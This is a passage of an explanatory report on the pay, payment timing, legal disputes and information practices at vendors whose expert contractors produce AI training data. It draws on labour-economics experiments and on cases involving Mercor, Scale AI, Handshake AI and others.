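| Elasticity of staying | Share leaving each month after the raise | Monthly saving per place |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24.3 per cent | $22 |
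| 0.24 | 23.3 per cent | $52 |
| 1 | 17.5 per cent | $225 |
| 2 | 9.3 per cent | $473 |

The elasticity would have to be a little above 2 before lower turnover alone paid for the raise. If a vendor's experts respond to pay as the warehouse workers did, the raise would also have to lead to better or faster work to cover its cost.

### Why a low elasticity gives the buyer power over wages

A buyer has power over wages, which economists call monopsony power, when it can pay less without losing many workers. With an elasticity of 0.1, a buyer on Mechanical Turk who halved the pay for a task would lose only about 7 per cent of the work.

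When the supply of experts responds weakly to pay, it is also expensive for a vendor to expand. Suppose a vendor has 100 experts working at $80 an hour and wants one more. If the elasticity of supply is 0.5, it must raise pay by 2 per cent, or $1.60, to attract 1 per cent more people. If everyone gets the same rate, the vendor pays the extra expert $81.60 and each of the other 100 an extra $1.60, so hiring her costs about $242 an hour. It would hire her only if an hour of her work were worth at least that much. With an elasticity of 4, she would cost about $100.

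In general, if an extra hour of work is worth p to the buyer and the elasticity is η, the wage that gives the buyer the highest profit is

w = p × η ÷ (1 + η).

The wage is a third of what the work is worth when the elasticity of labour supply is 0.5, and 80 per cent when it is 4. Dube and colleagues combine the elasticities of attracting and keeping workers, and calculate that people on Mechanical Turk receive less than 20 per cent of the value of their work if buyers fully use their power to set pay.

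Buyers have a surprising amount of power on a site where workers can choose among many tasks. Dube and colleagues suggest this is because workers have strong and varied tastes in tasks and find it hard to compare jobs. The site doesn't let workers sort tasks by real hourly pay, and some buyers approve payment less reliably than others.

Expert annotators can compare advertised hourly rates more easily than effective rates. Vendors also have more freedom than the formula assumes, because they can pay more for one project or to one recruit without raising everyone else's pay. This makes it cheaper to hire an extra expert, but it also lets a vendor pay each person close to the least they will accept.

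A rare skill offers some protection from competition. Stanton and Thomas (2025), in *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms*, modelled an online market for short-term jobs and found that workers keep a meaningful share of the gains. This is partly because workers differ from each other, and partly because the average buyer considers only 18 of them before hiring, so similar workers seldom compete directly. A physicist with an unusual speciality may benefit in the same way, but someone doing the same task as several hundred others in a Slack channel probably doesn't.

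### Would experts respond more strongly?

Pay probably affects whether experts stay, since many have other work or can switch to a rival vendor. A lawyer with paying clients has little reason to accept less than she would earn from an extra evening of legal work.

Other factors could weaken experts' response to pay. Joining another vendor may require a new interview, background check and training course. For someone who earns a few hundred dollars a month on the side, an interesting project could matter more than an extra $8 an hour. Experts who depend on annotation for their income may have to accept a lower rate. Professional training does not guarantee a high elasticity either. Dube and colleagues note that their results are close to an estimate for nurses, which is among the lowest economists have published.

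An average for all experts would probably hide large differences between them. In *Reservation Wages and Workers' Valuation of Job Flexibility*, Chen, Ding and colleagues used a field experiment at Uber that varied drivers' expected pay. The drivers could all work almost whenever they liked, yet their responses differed systematically. If experts vary in the same way, a vendor that lets its pay rates fall will first lose the people with the best alternatives, who may also be the hardest to replace.

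*Monopsony in Labor Markets* (Sokolova and Sorensen, 2020) collected 1,320 estimates of how labour supply responds to wages, from 53 studies. Studies that measured this response directly gave lower elasticities than those that inferred it from how wages respond to employment. To get a figure for experts, a vendor would need to vary its rates at random and record who accepted the next project.

### How people respond to pay cuts

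A rate of $70 that a new expert might accept may insult one who earned $90 last week. Chen and Horton's *Are Online Labor Markets Spot Markets for Tasks* examines whether online workers judge each task on its price alone or, like employees, expect their pay to continue.

In the experiment, Mechanical Turk workers transcribed three paragraphs of blurred Dutch text at 10 cents each, or about $3.60 an hour. Chen and Horton then asked most of them whether they wanted to transcribe a fourth. They offered one group the same 10 cents and the others 3 cents, with different explanations or none.

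| Offer for the fourth paragraph | People in group | Share who did it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cents, as before | 23 | 74 per cent |
| 3 cents, no reason given | 17 | 41 per cent |
| 3 cents, because people work faster after three paragraphs | 25 | 68 per cent |
| 3 cents, because some other workers accept it | 25 | 64 per cent |
| 3 cents, because the buyer wants to pay as little as possible | 23 | about 30 per cent |
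| 3 cents, after a question about what would be fair | 24 | 33 per cent |
| 3 cents, shown on the next page with no question about continuing | 26 | 100 per cent |

A buyer who gave a reasonable explanation kept nearly as many workers as one who didn't cut pay at all. Since all the 3-cent offers were worth the same, workers who cared only about pay should have accepted them equally often. The groups were small, and the 27-point gap between the productivity explanation and no explanation could fairly easily be due to chance. The evidence is firmer when Chen and Horton combine the two reasonable explanations and compare them with the profit explanation and the unexplained cut, which gives a difference of 31 points.

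The unexplained cut also had a larger effect than the pay differences in the experiments that Dube and colleagues analysed. Pay fell by 70 per cent and acceptance by 44 per cent, an elasticity of roughly 0.4 to 0.6 depending on the calculation. Workers may have judged the new rate against their previous one, but the cut was also much deeper than most of the pay differences in those experiments.

People who accepted the pay cut after hearing about the buyer's profits made about 50 per cent more errors than those who accepted it without being given a reason, after adjusting for their earlier accuracy. Only about seven people were in the first group, so this is weak evidence of retaliation.

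The last row of the table is harder to interpret. Everyone continued when the lower rate appeared above the next paragraph, with a button for leaving at the bottom. Some may have thought they had to finish that paragraph to receive their earlier pay, and others perhaps carried on out of habit. The experiment ended minutes later, so it could not show whether people would have come back the next day. It is therefore weak evidence that a vendor should lower rates quietly.

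Chen and Horton also describe an earlier study of employees by Jerald Greenberg. Two factories temporarily cut pay by 15 per cent. At one, the chief executive spent over an hour explaining the decision and answering questions, while at the other the managers explained it only briefly. Theft rose at both factories, but less where the explanation was thorough. Only two factories cut pay, so other differences between them could explain the result.

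### Mercor's change from $21 to $16 an hour

In November 2025, Mercor told thousands of contractors that Musen, a project for Meta, was ending because of "project scope changes". Ngo (2025), in *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*, dates the announcement to 11 November. Soon afterwards, Mercor offered the contractors places on a new project, Nova, at $16 an hour instead of $21. According to Business Insider, two people who had worked on Musen said it employed more than 5,000 people at its peak. Contractors said Mercor had recently told them Musen would last until the end of the year.

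These were general annotators, so the case is only indirect evidence about experts. Forbes spoke with five of them, who reviewed video and audio from Reels, Meta's short-video service. Their rates were far below the $95 average that Foody had quoted in September. If 5,000 of Mercor's 30,000 contractors were earning $21, the other 25,000 would have had to average about $110 for the overall average to be $95.

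Mercor said by email that the new rate would come with steadier work and a higher limit on weekly hours. The promise of steadier work had some value, since Musen had often paused and restarted. But the hourly rate fell by 24 per cent, so a contractor needed 31 per cent more hours to earn the same amount. Someone who had worked 20 hours a week on Musen would have needed just over 26 on Nova.

Mercor's spokesperson called the information "inaccurate" but would not say which details were wrong. The company said it tells contractors throughout that the work is temporary and project-based. Meta declined to comment. According to its guide for clients, Mercor agrees on pay rates with the client, so the lower rate may not have been its decision alone.

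Contractors saw Mercor's new contract as a pay cut, even though the old one had formally ended. This is the reaction one would expect from Chen and Horton's experiment. One contractor who moved to Nova said the tasks were the same "but for $5 less an hour". That contractor wanted to join a boycott but needed the income. Another described a similar change on a different project, where the new rate was $10 lower.

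Neither Mercor nor the journalists published how many people accepted the cut. Even a high number would be hard to interpret, because people who accept a cut out of need may leave as soon as they find something better. Experts with other work would have been freer to refuse. Demand for experts was also rising at the time. Elon Musk's company xAI had dismissed more than 500 data labellers in September as it shifted towards better-paid specialists.

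### Lawsuits over unpaid time and contractor status

Several workers have sued vendors over unpaid time, often arguing that they were legally employees. If the chemist in the earlier example were an employee, the vendor would owe her at least the minimum wage for her eight unpaid hours. The vendor might respond by lowering its rates or hiring fewer people. In Stanton and Thomas's model, employment rules that raise buyers' labour costs leave both buyers and workers worse off, because buyers post fewer jobs and hire less often. AI laboratories may be less sensitive to cost than the average buyer of freelance work. If so, experts would lose fewer jobs than the model predicts.

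The case against Scale AI has progressed furthest. Steve McKinney, a former worker, sued the company, the staffing firm HireArt and several executives in December 2024. King & Siegel, a law firm that represents employees, summarises the complaint in *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*. McKinney alleged that Scale AI took periodic screenshots of workers' computers, docked their pay when tasks took longer than it had estimated and moved them to lower-paid projects without notice.

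California law presumes a worker is an employee unless the company proves that it does not control how the person works, that the work lies outside its usual business, and that the person runs an independent business doing the same kind of work. The second condition is especially hard to prove for a vendor whose main product is training data.

Scale AI disputed the claims and agreed to pay $12.5 million without admitting liability. The settlement covers people who worked for the company while living in California between 10 December 2020 and 28 February 2026. The court has preliminarily approved it. Because the parties settled, the court did not decide whether the workers were employees.

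In another suit against Scale AI, filed in May 2025, a woman alleges that the company discouraged her from recording overtime and certain meetings as working hours. On the same day, the US Department of Labor dropped an investigation into Scale AI, HireArt and the freelance marketplace Upwork, according to Gazetteer SF.

In *Another AI data annotation company gets sued*, Dzieza writes that the class action against Surge AI alleges misclassification and a failure to pay contractors for the extensive training and tests they had to complete before starting a project. Such unpaid hours reduce an expert's effective rate. The law firm that brought the suit also represented workers against Scale AI.

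Mercor's case is at an earlier stage. On 8 May 2026, a worker named White filed a proposed class action in a federal court in Texas, accusing Mercor of treating more than 30,000 workers as contractors to avoid payroll taxes and benefits (Koo, 2026, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*). In June, the company asked the judge to send the dispute to a private arbitrator (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*).

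## When experts are paid

The main vendors pay experts between a few days and three weeks after they do the work, if nothing goes wrong. A failed review, a missed deadline or wrong bank details can delay payment by weeks or cancel it.

### From finished task to bank account

Suppose the chemist from the earlier example, who earns $90 an hour, lives in Canada and works 20 hours in a week for Mercor. She should receive $1,800.

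**Submission.** The program Insightful records her hours and takes a few screenshots an hour. According to Mercor's *Time Tracking & Pay Policies*, she can't add time by hand. If she forgets to start the timer, she has to ask her project contact for a correction and supply evidence, and Mercor doesn't promise to grant it. Handshake AI would also require her to complete and submit each task successfully before paying her for it.

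Mercor says it removes hours only for policy breaches, spam, or time not spent working on the project. A person decides after checking the screenshots and activity logs. A contractor is still paid by the hour for poor work, though it can get her removed from the project. If a reviewer removes four of her hours, she gets an email before payday and is paid $1,440 for the rest. She has one week to dispute the decision, and Mercor's answer is final. The company also tells contractors who lose hours this way not to expect further work on that project.

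On Alignerr, a vendor owned by the data company Labelbox, some projects pay per task, and only after the task has passed review. Others pay only if a reviewer also marks the task as accepted, so an expert could finish a task and earn nothing.

**Payroll cut-off.** Mercor's working week ends at 11:59 p.m. on Friday in India, which in winter is 10:29 a.m. on Friday in California. Work done before the cut-off is paid five days later, while work done later that Friday is paid after twelve days. Mercor warns contractors in the Americas that work late on Thursday falls into the next period because it is already Friday in India. This contradicts its own timetable, which counts Friday in India as part of the current week.

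**Transfer.** On Wednesday, Mercor releases the money to Stripe, a payment company, which holds a contractor's first payout for seven days. Mercor says a standard transfer to her bank is then free and takes up to five business days. An instant transfer takes about half an hour and costs 1 per cent, or $18 on her $1,800. If it brings the money a week sooner, the fee is equivalent to borrowing at more than 50 per cent a year.

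Several problems can delay a payment. Stripe can pause an account until the contractor supplies more documents, and Mercor can't lift the hold. If she enters the wrong bank details, the payment fails and a new attempt takes 10 to 15 business days. In countries that Stripe doesn't serve, Mercor uses Wise, which emails the contractor a link to claim each payment. If the link expires, she has to ask Mercor for a new one.

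**Currency conversion.** Mercor's contracts are in US dollars, and the payment company converts the money at payout. If the US dollar falls 2 per cent against the Canadian dollar while she waits, she loses the equivalent of $36, though the US dollar could just as easily rise.

Low-paid task workers in poorer countries can have much more trouble with the last two steps. *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people whose earnings from online platforms averaged about $59 a month. Of these, 120 had used unofficial intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates to get their money into Egypt. The platform Clickworker held one respondent's earnings for 39 days before sending them to PayPal, where they had to stay until the start of the next month.

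### The vendors' schedules

Most vendors publish a fixed timetable. Handshake AI pays by Wednesday afternoon for the previous week, Monday to Sunday, and Alignerr pays by Friday for the same period. When Alignerr hires experts through Upwork, Upwork's rules for hourly contracts apply, and earnings become available ten days after the week ends. micro1's *Payroll policy* sets two paydays a month, around the 5th and the 20th.

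The dates below show when experts would be paid under each timetable for a task finished on Monday 16 November 2026 and another finished on Sunday 22 November, assuming that reviewers approve each task immediately.

| Vendor | Pays | Monday's task | Sunday's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handshake AI | weekly | 25 November (9 days) | 25 November (3 days) |
| Mercor | weekly | 25 November (9 days) | 2 December (10 days) |
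| Alignerr | weekly | by 27 November (11 days) | by 27 November (5 days) |
| Alignerr through Upwork | weekly | 2 December (16 days) | 2 December (10 days) |
| micro1 | twice a month | 7 December (21 days) | 7 December (15 days) |

micro1's payday would have been 5 December, but that is a Saturday, so the payment moves to Monday. Contractors in the United States may wait another business day. These are the dates on which the vendor releases the money, and banks can take several days more. micro1 also sends a notice of approval about two days before the money, which it admits often confuses people.

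DataAnnotation, Surge AI's platform, has no fixed payday. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, contractors record their own hours, wait a few days for approval and then request a transfer. The money reaches PayPal within a few days. Elsewhere, DataAnnotation gives the wait as one to three days after the work.

Neevo, a site for general online tasks, paid only when everyone on a job had finished or the deadline had passed, which made the payment date almost impossible to predict. In the example from Neevo's *How You'll Get Paid*, 20 people each have 100 tasks, and the first to finish must wait for the other 19.

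### Late, disputed and withheld pay

In the winter of 2025–26, Handshake AI suspended several contractors who had been working on projects for OpenAI. They told Business Insider that they had received no warning and that several of them had not been paid for completed work, in some cases dozens of hours of it. McCormack Law Firm's *Locked Out of Work and Left Unpaid* summarises the dispute. The company told the contractors they had broken their contracts by taking longer over tasks than its internal benchmarks allowed or by working from places the contract prohibited. At least one contractor disputed this and said nobody had raised the matter during the work. Support staff told some contractors that the decision was final. In another case, a contractor reportedly recovered money from the company.

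A worker in India had a similar experience on a much smaller scale at Outlier, Scale AI's platform. The worker spent about five hours a day for three days comparing chatbot answers. The first $5 or so had not arrived after a week, but the worker continued and earned another $20 to $30. Outlier then suspended the account for an unspecified breach of policy and paid nothing. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, for which reporters held more than 50 in-depth interviews, describes this case and that of a teacher with a PhD. The teacher spent two hours reworking a document and fixed one of two faults that the system had flagged, but could not find the other before the timer ran out, and so stood to earn nothing for the task. Outlier replied to the reporters but did not answer their specific questions.

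Outlier says in *A better way to pay* that it resolved 96 per cent of enquiries about pay within ten days over a twelve-week period. It doesn't say how many enquiries there were, so the figure can't show how often payments go wrong. For the remaining 4 per cent, the wait was longer than an ordinary weekly pay cycle.

Alignerr promises to pay by the following Friday, but Breaking Even This Week, a newsletter that counts complaints in workers' online posts, reported a sharp rise in posts about late payment there. One was titled "5 Weeks Without a Payment". Like journalists' interviews, such posts over-represent people with a grievance.

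### Frequency, delay and predictability

Frequency is how often money arrives, delay is the time between doing the work and being paid for it, and predictability is how accurately the expert can name the date and amount in advance. A vendor could pay every Friday for work done six weeks earlier, which is frequent and predictable but slow. Another could usually pay within three days but sometimes take up to forty, which makes the payment date hard to predict.

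All of these matter when a worker is short of cash. Someone whose rent is due on the 1st may have to borrow if her money comes on the 5th. A constant delay does most of its harm at the start, because once the first payment arrives, money keeps coming at the usual rate, though each payment is for older work. Before then, a newcomer has to work for one to three weeks with no income from the vendor, and at Mercor for another week because of Stripe's hold. If she needs money quickly, this is when she is most likely to take other work.

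**Impatience** is a preference for having money sooner even when there are no bills to pay. A delay of a few weeks should cost an impatient worker little. Someone who borrows on a credit card at 20 per cent a year to cover a 30-day wait loses about 1.6 per cent of their pay, or $1.48 an hour on a $90 rate.

If the chemist thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that she won't be paid at all, her expected pay falls by $4.50 an hour, about three times the cost of the month's delay. She also stands to lose more the longer payment is delayed. At 15 hours a week, she is owed $1,350 after one week without payment and $6,750 after five, so it makes sense for her to stop working after a missed payday until the money comes. Frequent payment protects her because she finds out sooner whether the vendor pays.

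An unpaid balance may also delay someone's departure. The Handshake AI contractors had no effective way to appeal, and an expert who fears the same treatment may prefer to stay on good terms until her money arrives. She would then leave just after payday, so a vendor that sees many experts quit at that point should look at its payment process before it raises its rates.

### What experiments have found

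Companies that sell payment services say faster pay keeps workers. Airtm's *Innovation in Crowd Retention* (2024) claims that converting earnings into local currency in under ten minutes significantly improves retention, but offers no data. Stripe quotes an engineering manager at Handshake AI, who says its users care about the accuracy and speed of payments. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that anyone left because of a delay.

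The best-known experiment on delayed pay is in DellaVigna and Pope's *What Motivates Effort?* (2018). They recruited nearly 10,000 people on Mechanical Turk to press the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes, scoring one point for each pair. Everyone received a flat $1. Some groups also earned a cent for every 100 points, and the researchers varied when that bonus would arrive.

| Bonus | Average points |
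|---|---|
| None | 1,521 |
| 1 cent per 100 points, within a day | 2,029 |
| The same, two weeks later | 2,004 |
| The same, four weeks later | 1,970 |

A delay of four weeks lowered output by about 3 per cent. With around 550 people in each group, a difference that small could be due to chance. The task may also have been a weak test, since a bonus ten times as large raised the average only to 2,175. The result suggests that impatience alone is a minor influence. But we can't infer from it how an expert would react to a missed payday, because the experiment measured ten minutes of effort for a bonus of about 20 cents, and participants knew the payment date beforehand and had little reason to doubt they would get the money.

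Being short of cash had a clearer effect on low-income factory workers in India. In *Do Financial Concerns Make Workers Less Productive?*, Kaur, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025) varied when piece-rate workers received their earnings, so that some got a large sum earlier than others. The workers paid earlier used the money to pay debts and buy household essentials. Their output then rose by 7 per cent and they made fewer mistakes, with most of the gain among the poorest. The study measured productivity, not quitting, but a vendor that wants careful rubrics has reason to care about both.

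Evidence on turnover itself comes mostly from studies of earned wage access, a service that lets employees draw part of their wages before payday. In *The Power of the Salary Link*, Baker and Kumar (2018) used data from the provider PayActiv and reported lower turnover among employees who used the service. But employees choose whether to enrol and have to stay long enough to do so, so the service may not be the cause of the difference.

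An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Of 100 new employees, 30 leave in the first month, before anyone has signed up for the service. Half of the other 70 then sign up, and 7 people from each half leave over the next two months, so the service has made no difference. Yet only 20 per cent of users have left, compared with 57 per cent of the 65 non-users, because the non-users include everyone who left in the first month. A provider could avoid the error by offering the service at randomly chosen workplaces and comparing all employees there, whether or not they used it, with all employees at the other workplaces.

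### Workers who prefer to be paid later

Some people will give up money to be paid less often. Casaburi and Macchiavello (2019), in *Demand and Supply of Infrequent Payments as a Commitment Device*, studied Kenyan dairy farmers who deliver milk every day. When the researchers let them choose, most chose a single monthly payment, even though the price for milk paid for daily was about 15 per cent higher. The monthly payment helped them save for large purchases because they could not spend the money before the month ended. They were much less willing to wait for payment from private traders, who might never pay, than from their cooperative.

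Brune, Chyn and Kerwin (2021), in *Pay Me Later*, let workers on a Malawian tea estate defer part of their wages for three months without interest. About half of those offered this accepted. They saved more and spent more on large items when the money came, and two years later, after further rounds of the scheme, their homes were in better condition. A follow-up experiment suggested that workers liked the scheme partly because it protected them from their own temptation to spend.

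The farmers and tea workers chose to wait for their pay, knew when it would come and trusted the payer, so these findings don't mean that workers like late payment. An expert whose earnings are still "pending" after five weeks has none of these advantages. DataAnnotation's payment on request comes closest to serving both those who want to be paid promptly and those who prefer to wait, since contractors can withdraw their earnings promptly or let them build up. Mercor says it can't hold or combine weekly payouts, even for contractors who ask.

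A physician who annotates in the evenings already has a salary and a savings account, so she gains little from daily pay or enforced saving. Moving her payday from Friday to Wednesday would probably not make her more likely to stay, but being refused pay for two hours of work could easily make her leave.

The date matters more to someone like Chris, the television writer with no other income. He has good reason to work more hours for whichever vendor pays faster. An instant transfer would help him through a bad week, but each one would cost him 1 per cent, or $18 on every $1,800, to solve a problem the vendor caused. Vendors could help both groups by keeping to a stated date and by paying the undisputed part of a balance while they investigate the rest.

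### Legal deadlines for paying freelancers

Employees in the United States generally have a legal right to regular paydays. Contractors' paydays have long depended on their contracts, but several states now set minimum rules.

New York State's Freelance Isn't Free Act took effect on 28 August 2024. It applies once a freelancer's work for a client is worth at least $800, counting all contracts between them over the previous 120 days. An expert reaches that in about nine hours at $90 an hour, or in 50 hours at the $16 an hour that Mercor offered on Nova. The client must provide a written contract and pay by the date in it, or within 30 days of the end of the work if the contract gives no date. Once work has started, the client can't demand that the freelancer accept less in return for prompt payment. A freelancer who wins a claim for late payment can recover double the unpaid amount, plus legal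 fees.

As worded, the Act covers most human-data work done by individual contractors in New York. It excludes lawyers only when they are contracted to practice law, which probably doesn't include writing a rubric. It excludes all licensed medical professionals, so a physician who checks a chatbot's answers has less protection than a lawyer who does the same work.

The Act would not speed up the vendors' ordinary payment schedules. All the schedules in the table are well within 30 days, and the Act doesn't limit how late a payment date the contract can set. It would help an expert whose vendor missed that date. If a vendor says, as Handshake AI did, that an expert forfeited her pay by breaking the rules, a court would first have to decide whether the vendor owed her anything, though the prospect of paying double might still encourage a settlement.

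No court seems to have applied the Act to a training-data vendor yet. A New Yorker working for a company in San Francisco probably has a reasonable claim, but the chemist in Canada would struggle to show that New York law applies to her. A contract may also require disputes to go to a private arbitrator, as Mercor argues its contract does in the Texas misclassification case.

Illinois has had a similar law since July 2024, with a threshold of $500, and California since January 2025, with a threshold of $250. California's law covers only listed professional services, including those of writers, editors and translators. A physicist who writes test questions may not fit any of the categories.

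Some states limit the time between paydays for employees, and an expert who proves that she is legally an employee gains that protection. Law360's *Worker Accuses Outsourcing Co. Of Pay Errors* reports that a former customer support worker has sued an outsourcing company in Massachusetts, alleging that its twice-monthly payroll by itself made wages late. micro1 also pays its contractors twice a month.

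## What experts are told and what is recorded about them

The payday is one of the few facts about a project that most vendors state exactly. An expert deciding whether to accept or stay on a project may also want to know who the client is, what her colleagues earn, how long the work will last, how reviewers will score it, what could get her removed and what the vendor records about her. Vendors tend to publish hourly rates and long privacy policies, but often don't name the client or explain why they closed an account.

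Experts who are given more information may find a reason to stay, or they may realize that they would be better off leaving.

### The client and the purpose of the work

Vendors tell experts the task and the field, but may identify the project only by a code name, such as Mercor's Musen and Nova. They do this to keep clients' work secret. A list of questions that a laboratory's newest model cannot answer would help its competitors, so experts sign confidentiality agreements before they start.

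Outsiders can often find out who a vendor's customers are, but it is harder for an expert to find out which customer will use her rubric. *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, an announcement by the Vienna privacy group noyb, lists Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Google, Anthropic and the US government among Scale AI's customers. Without the client's name, a lawyer whose firm is suing one of these companies can't check for a conflict of interest, and an expert who objects to military work can't rule out that she is doing it. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the US Department of War's AI office raised the ceiling of its agreement with Scale AI from $100 million to $500 million in May 2026, though that doesn't mean Outlier's experts work on military projects.

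A vendor could keep the client's name secret and still explain what the data is for. Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, tested whether such an explanation makes a difference. They hired 2,471 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and India, who thought it was an ordinary job, to mark cells in medical images. One group was told that they were marking tumour cells for cancer researchers who had more images than they could handle, and was thanked for helping. A second group was asked to mark "objects of interest" and given no reason. A third group got the same instructions as the second but was also told that their work would not be kept.

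All workers first had to watch a three-minute video and pass a quiz, both unpaid. They then earned 10 cents for the first image, 9 cents for the next, and so on down to 2 cents, and could stop after any image.

| What workers heard | Share who labelled at least one image | Average hourly earnings |
|---|---|---|
| The purpose, with thanks | 80.6 per cent | $1.34 |
| No purpose | 76.2 per cent | $1.40 |
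| No purpose, and the work would be discarded | 72.3 per cent | $1.48 |

Workers who knew the purpose were also about 23 per cent more likely to label five or more images. They probably earned less per hour because they kept going as the rate fell. Their work was not clearly more accurate. Workers who expected their labels to be thrown away labelled as many images as workers who were given no reason, but found about 7 per cent fewer of the cells.

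Explaining the purpose raised participation by 4.4 percentage points. In one of the pay experiments that Dube and colleagues reanalysed, raising the pay for a task from 3 to 5 cents added only 2.3 points. The tasks were different, so the comparison is rough, but an explanation costs almost nothing.

Chandler and Kapelner combined the explanation with thanks, so their experiment can't separate the effects of the two. It lasted a single session, and they warn that the results don't easily carry over to longer working relationships. The workers were also told they were helping cancer researchers, which is an unusually good cause. A copywriter who learns that her rubrics will teach a model to write advertisements may be less keen to continue, so an honest explanation could increase quits on a project like that.

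### Pay rates and what colleagues earn

Most experts know their own rate before they start, but they usually don't know what the client pays the vendor for their work or what the vendor pays other people on the same project.

Company totals reveal little about what individual workers earn. Scale AI's *Outlier Updates to Empower Contributors* (2025) says that hundreds of thousands of people had together earned hundreds of millions of dollars since 2023. That suggests an average of around $1,000 each, but the figures are too vague for a proper estimate. Carrer's *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* ("Exploited and watched", 2026) gives more detail, from an investigation by DiPLab, a research group that studies platform work, and Reversing.Works, a collective that analyses the software such platforms use. They interviewed 35 Outlier workers in Europe, most of them with university degrees, who remembered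 advertisements promising up to $30 or $40 an hour. Their average income was about €1,200 a month, 30 per cent below the cost of living. Monthly income also depends on how much work each person got, so this figure doesn't show that Outlier paid less per hour than it advertised.

Research on pay transparency comes mostly from ordinary employees. In *Inequality at Work*, Card, Mas and colleagues (2012) emailed randomly chosen University of California staff a link to a website listing public employees' salaries. Staff who earned less than the median for their unit and type of job became less satisfied and more interested in finding another job. Those above the median did not become more satisfied.

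*Fairness and Frictions* (Dube, Giuliano and Leonard, 2019) studied actual quits at a large American retailer. The retailer gave raises in fixed steps, so people who had earned within a cent of each other could end up 10 cents apart. Quits responded strongly to these differences, mainly because workers compared their pay with their colleagues' pay, and the response came mostly from those who earned less than their peers. A vendor that pays two lawyers different rates for the same rubrics runs a similar risk of losing the lower-paid one, especially if they can compare rates in a shared Slack channel.

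Cullen's review of the evidence, *Is Pay Transparency Good?* (2024), concludes that letting colleagues know each other's pay narrows the gaps between them but tends to lower average wages, because employers bargain harder. Suppose 100 lawyers earn $90 an hour and one asks for $110. A private raise would cost the vendor $20 for each hour she works, but if the other 99 found out and insisted on the same rate, it would cost $2,000 for each hour that all 100 work, so the vendor has good reason to refuse. Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson had earlier found that wages fell by about 2 per cent after American states protected employees' right to ask about colleagues' pay.

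They expect a smaller effect where employers post a fixed wage and don't negotiate with individuals. Many human-data projects work that way, so telling experts on them what their colleagues earn would probably not lower rates much. Information about pay at other employers, by contrast, increases competition and tends to raise wages, according to Cullen's review. The job board that publishes each vendor's median advertised rate gives experts this information, so a vendor that pays less than its rivals may lose people.

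### How long the work will last

Vendors seldom promise an end date because the client can cut or cancel its order, as it did on Katya's first project. Outlier's workers also struggle to find out whether there will be work later the same day. Carrer says the platform shows a batch of tasks to many people at once, and whoever clicks on a task first gets it. When the batch runs out, nobody knows when the next will appear, and Outlier doesn't pay for the wait.

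Most tasks have a time limit of around 20 minutes, and interviewees said that their pay halved if they ran over. A woman whom Carrer calls Clara worked there for two years. She finished each task as fast as she could and started the next at once, because otherwise someone else would take it. Even a rough idea of when the next batch would arrive would have let her do something else while she waited.

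### How work is scored

Experts receive written instructions and often comments from reviewers. They may not learn what score they need, how close they are to losing access or which of their answers the vendor is checking. The complaints of American data workers in the CWA and TechEquity report include unclear evaluation. Vendors have a reason to keep some of this secret, since a worker who recognised the test questions could answer those carefully and rush the rest.

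Hata and colleagues separated the standard, which can be public, from the test questions, which have to stay secret. In their Mechanical Turk experiment, each task contained 58 short descriptions of parts of images, and workers marked each as right or wrong. Three of the descriptions were hidden checks with known answers. A worker's rating was the share of her last 30 checks she got right. If her rating fell below the required level, the researchers rejected the task unless she had passed all three of its checks.

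People were randomly assigned to a strict standard of 96 per cent, which allowed one mistake in 30, or a lenient standard of 70 per cent. Half of each group saw the standard and their own current rating, while the other half saw only whether each task had passed.

| Standard | Workers in each half | Tasks completed with the standard visible | Tasks completed with the standard hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
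| 96 per cent | 267 | 2,702 | 2,630 |
| 70 per cent | 300 | 3,209 | 3,125 |

Accuracy was about the same in all four groups, between 93 and 95 per cent, but retention differed. Of the 267 people who could see the strict standard, 200 stopped once their rating had fallen below it. Under the visible lenient standard, almost everyone carried on after their rating dropped, and many brought it back above 96 per cent. People who could see the strict standard stayed for fewer tasks than those who could not, and the difference was statistically significant.

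The totals in the table don't show this loss. The totals and the test could both be right if openness led many people to stop early while a few did a great deal, because the test used the logarithm of each person's task count, which gives less weight to those few. Another published figure for the group that saw the strict standard implies only about 1,700 tasks, although the study's overall total fits the higher number in the table. The evidence that openness reduced the amount of work is therefore weaker than the evidence that it changed who did it.

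People who left may have been better off. Someone below the standard risked doing four minutes of work without pay, and each rejection lowered the approval rating she needed for other jobs. If the standard had been hidden, she would have learned that she fell short only from repeated rejections. The buyer lost people whose work it was likely to reject. This is an example of sorting, in which information helps people who don't fit a task leave sooner.

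The sorting was imperfect because 30 checks are a small sample. A worker who is right 97 per cent of the time will make at least two mistakes in about 23 per cent of such samples, so will sometimes fall below the standard by bad luck. Hata and colleagues suggest being more forgiving of mistakes by workers who have already done well, to lower their risk of rejection and keep more of them.

Telling workers their rank may discourage them more than telling them about a standard. Chandler and Kapelner mention an experiment by Barankay (2010), who posted identical image-labelling jobs and told some workers how they ranked against others. Those who learned their rank were less likely to return.

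Clear instructions help people meet a standard. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen of the Oxford Internet Institute compared rules with looser guidance in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023). In a legal project, "cite the relevant documents" would be loose guidance, and "give a file name and page number for every criterion" would be a rule. They divided 307 annotators among six combinations of instructions and pay, and found that rules improved accuracy at a lower cost than extra pay did. Annotators with clear rules were 14 per cent more accurate than those with vague instructions, and the group with both clear rules and extra pay did best, at 87.5 per cent.

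The annotators also found rules more helpful and the task easier. The experiment did not track who stayed, but an expert who understands the instructions will probably have less work rejected and spend less unpaid time disputing rejections. Rules are harder to write for a legal judgement than for labelling images, and a rule that is wrong in an unusual case could annoy a specialist more than having no rule.

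### Why a vendor removes someone

Vendors often publish general grounds for removal but say little about individual cases. The worker in India whom Outlier suspended did not learn what they had done wrong, and neither did the data worker R. Handshake AI, however, did give its contractors reasons.

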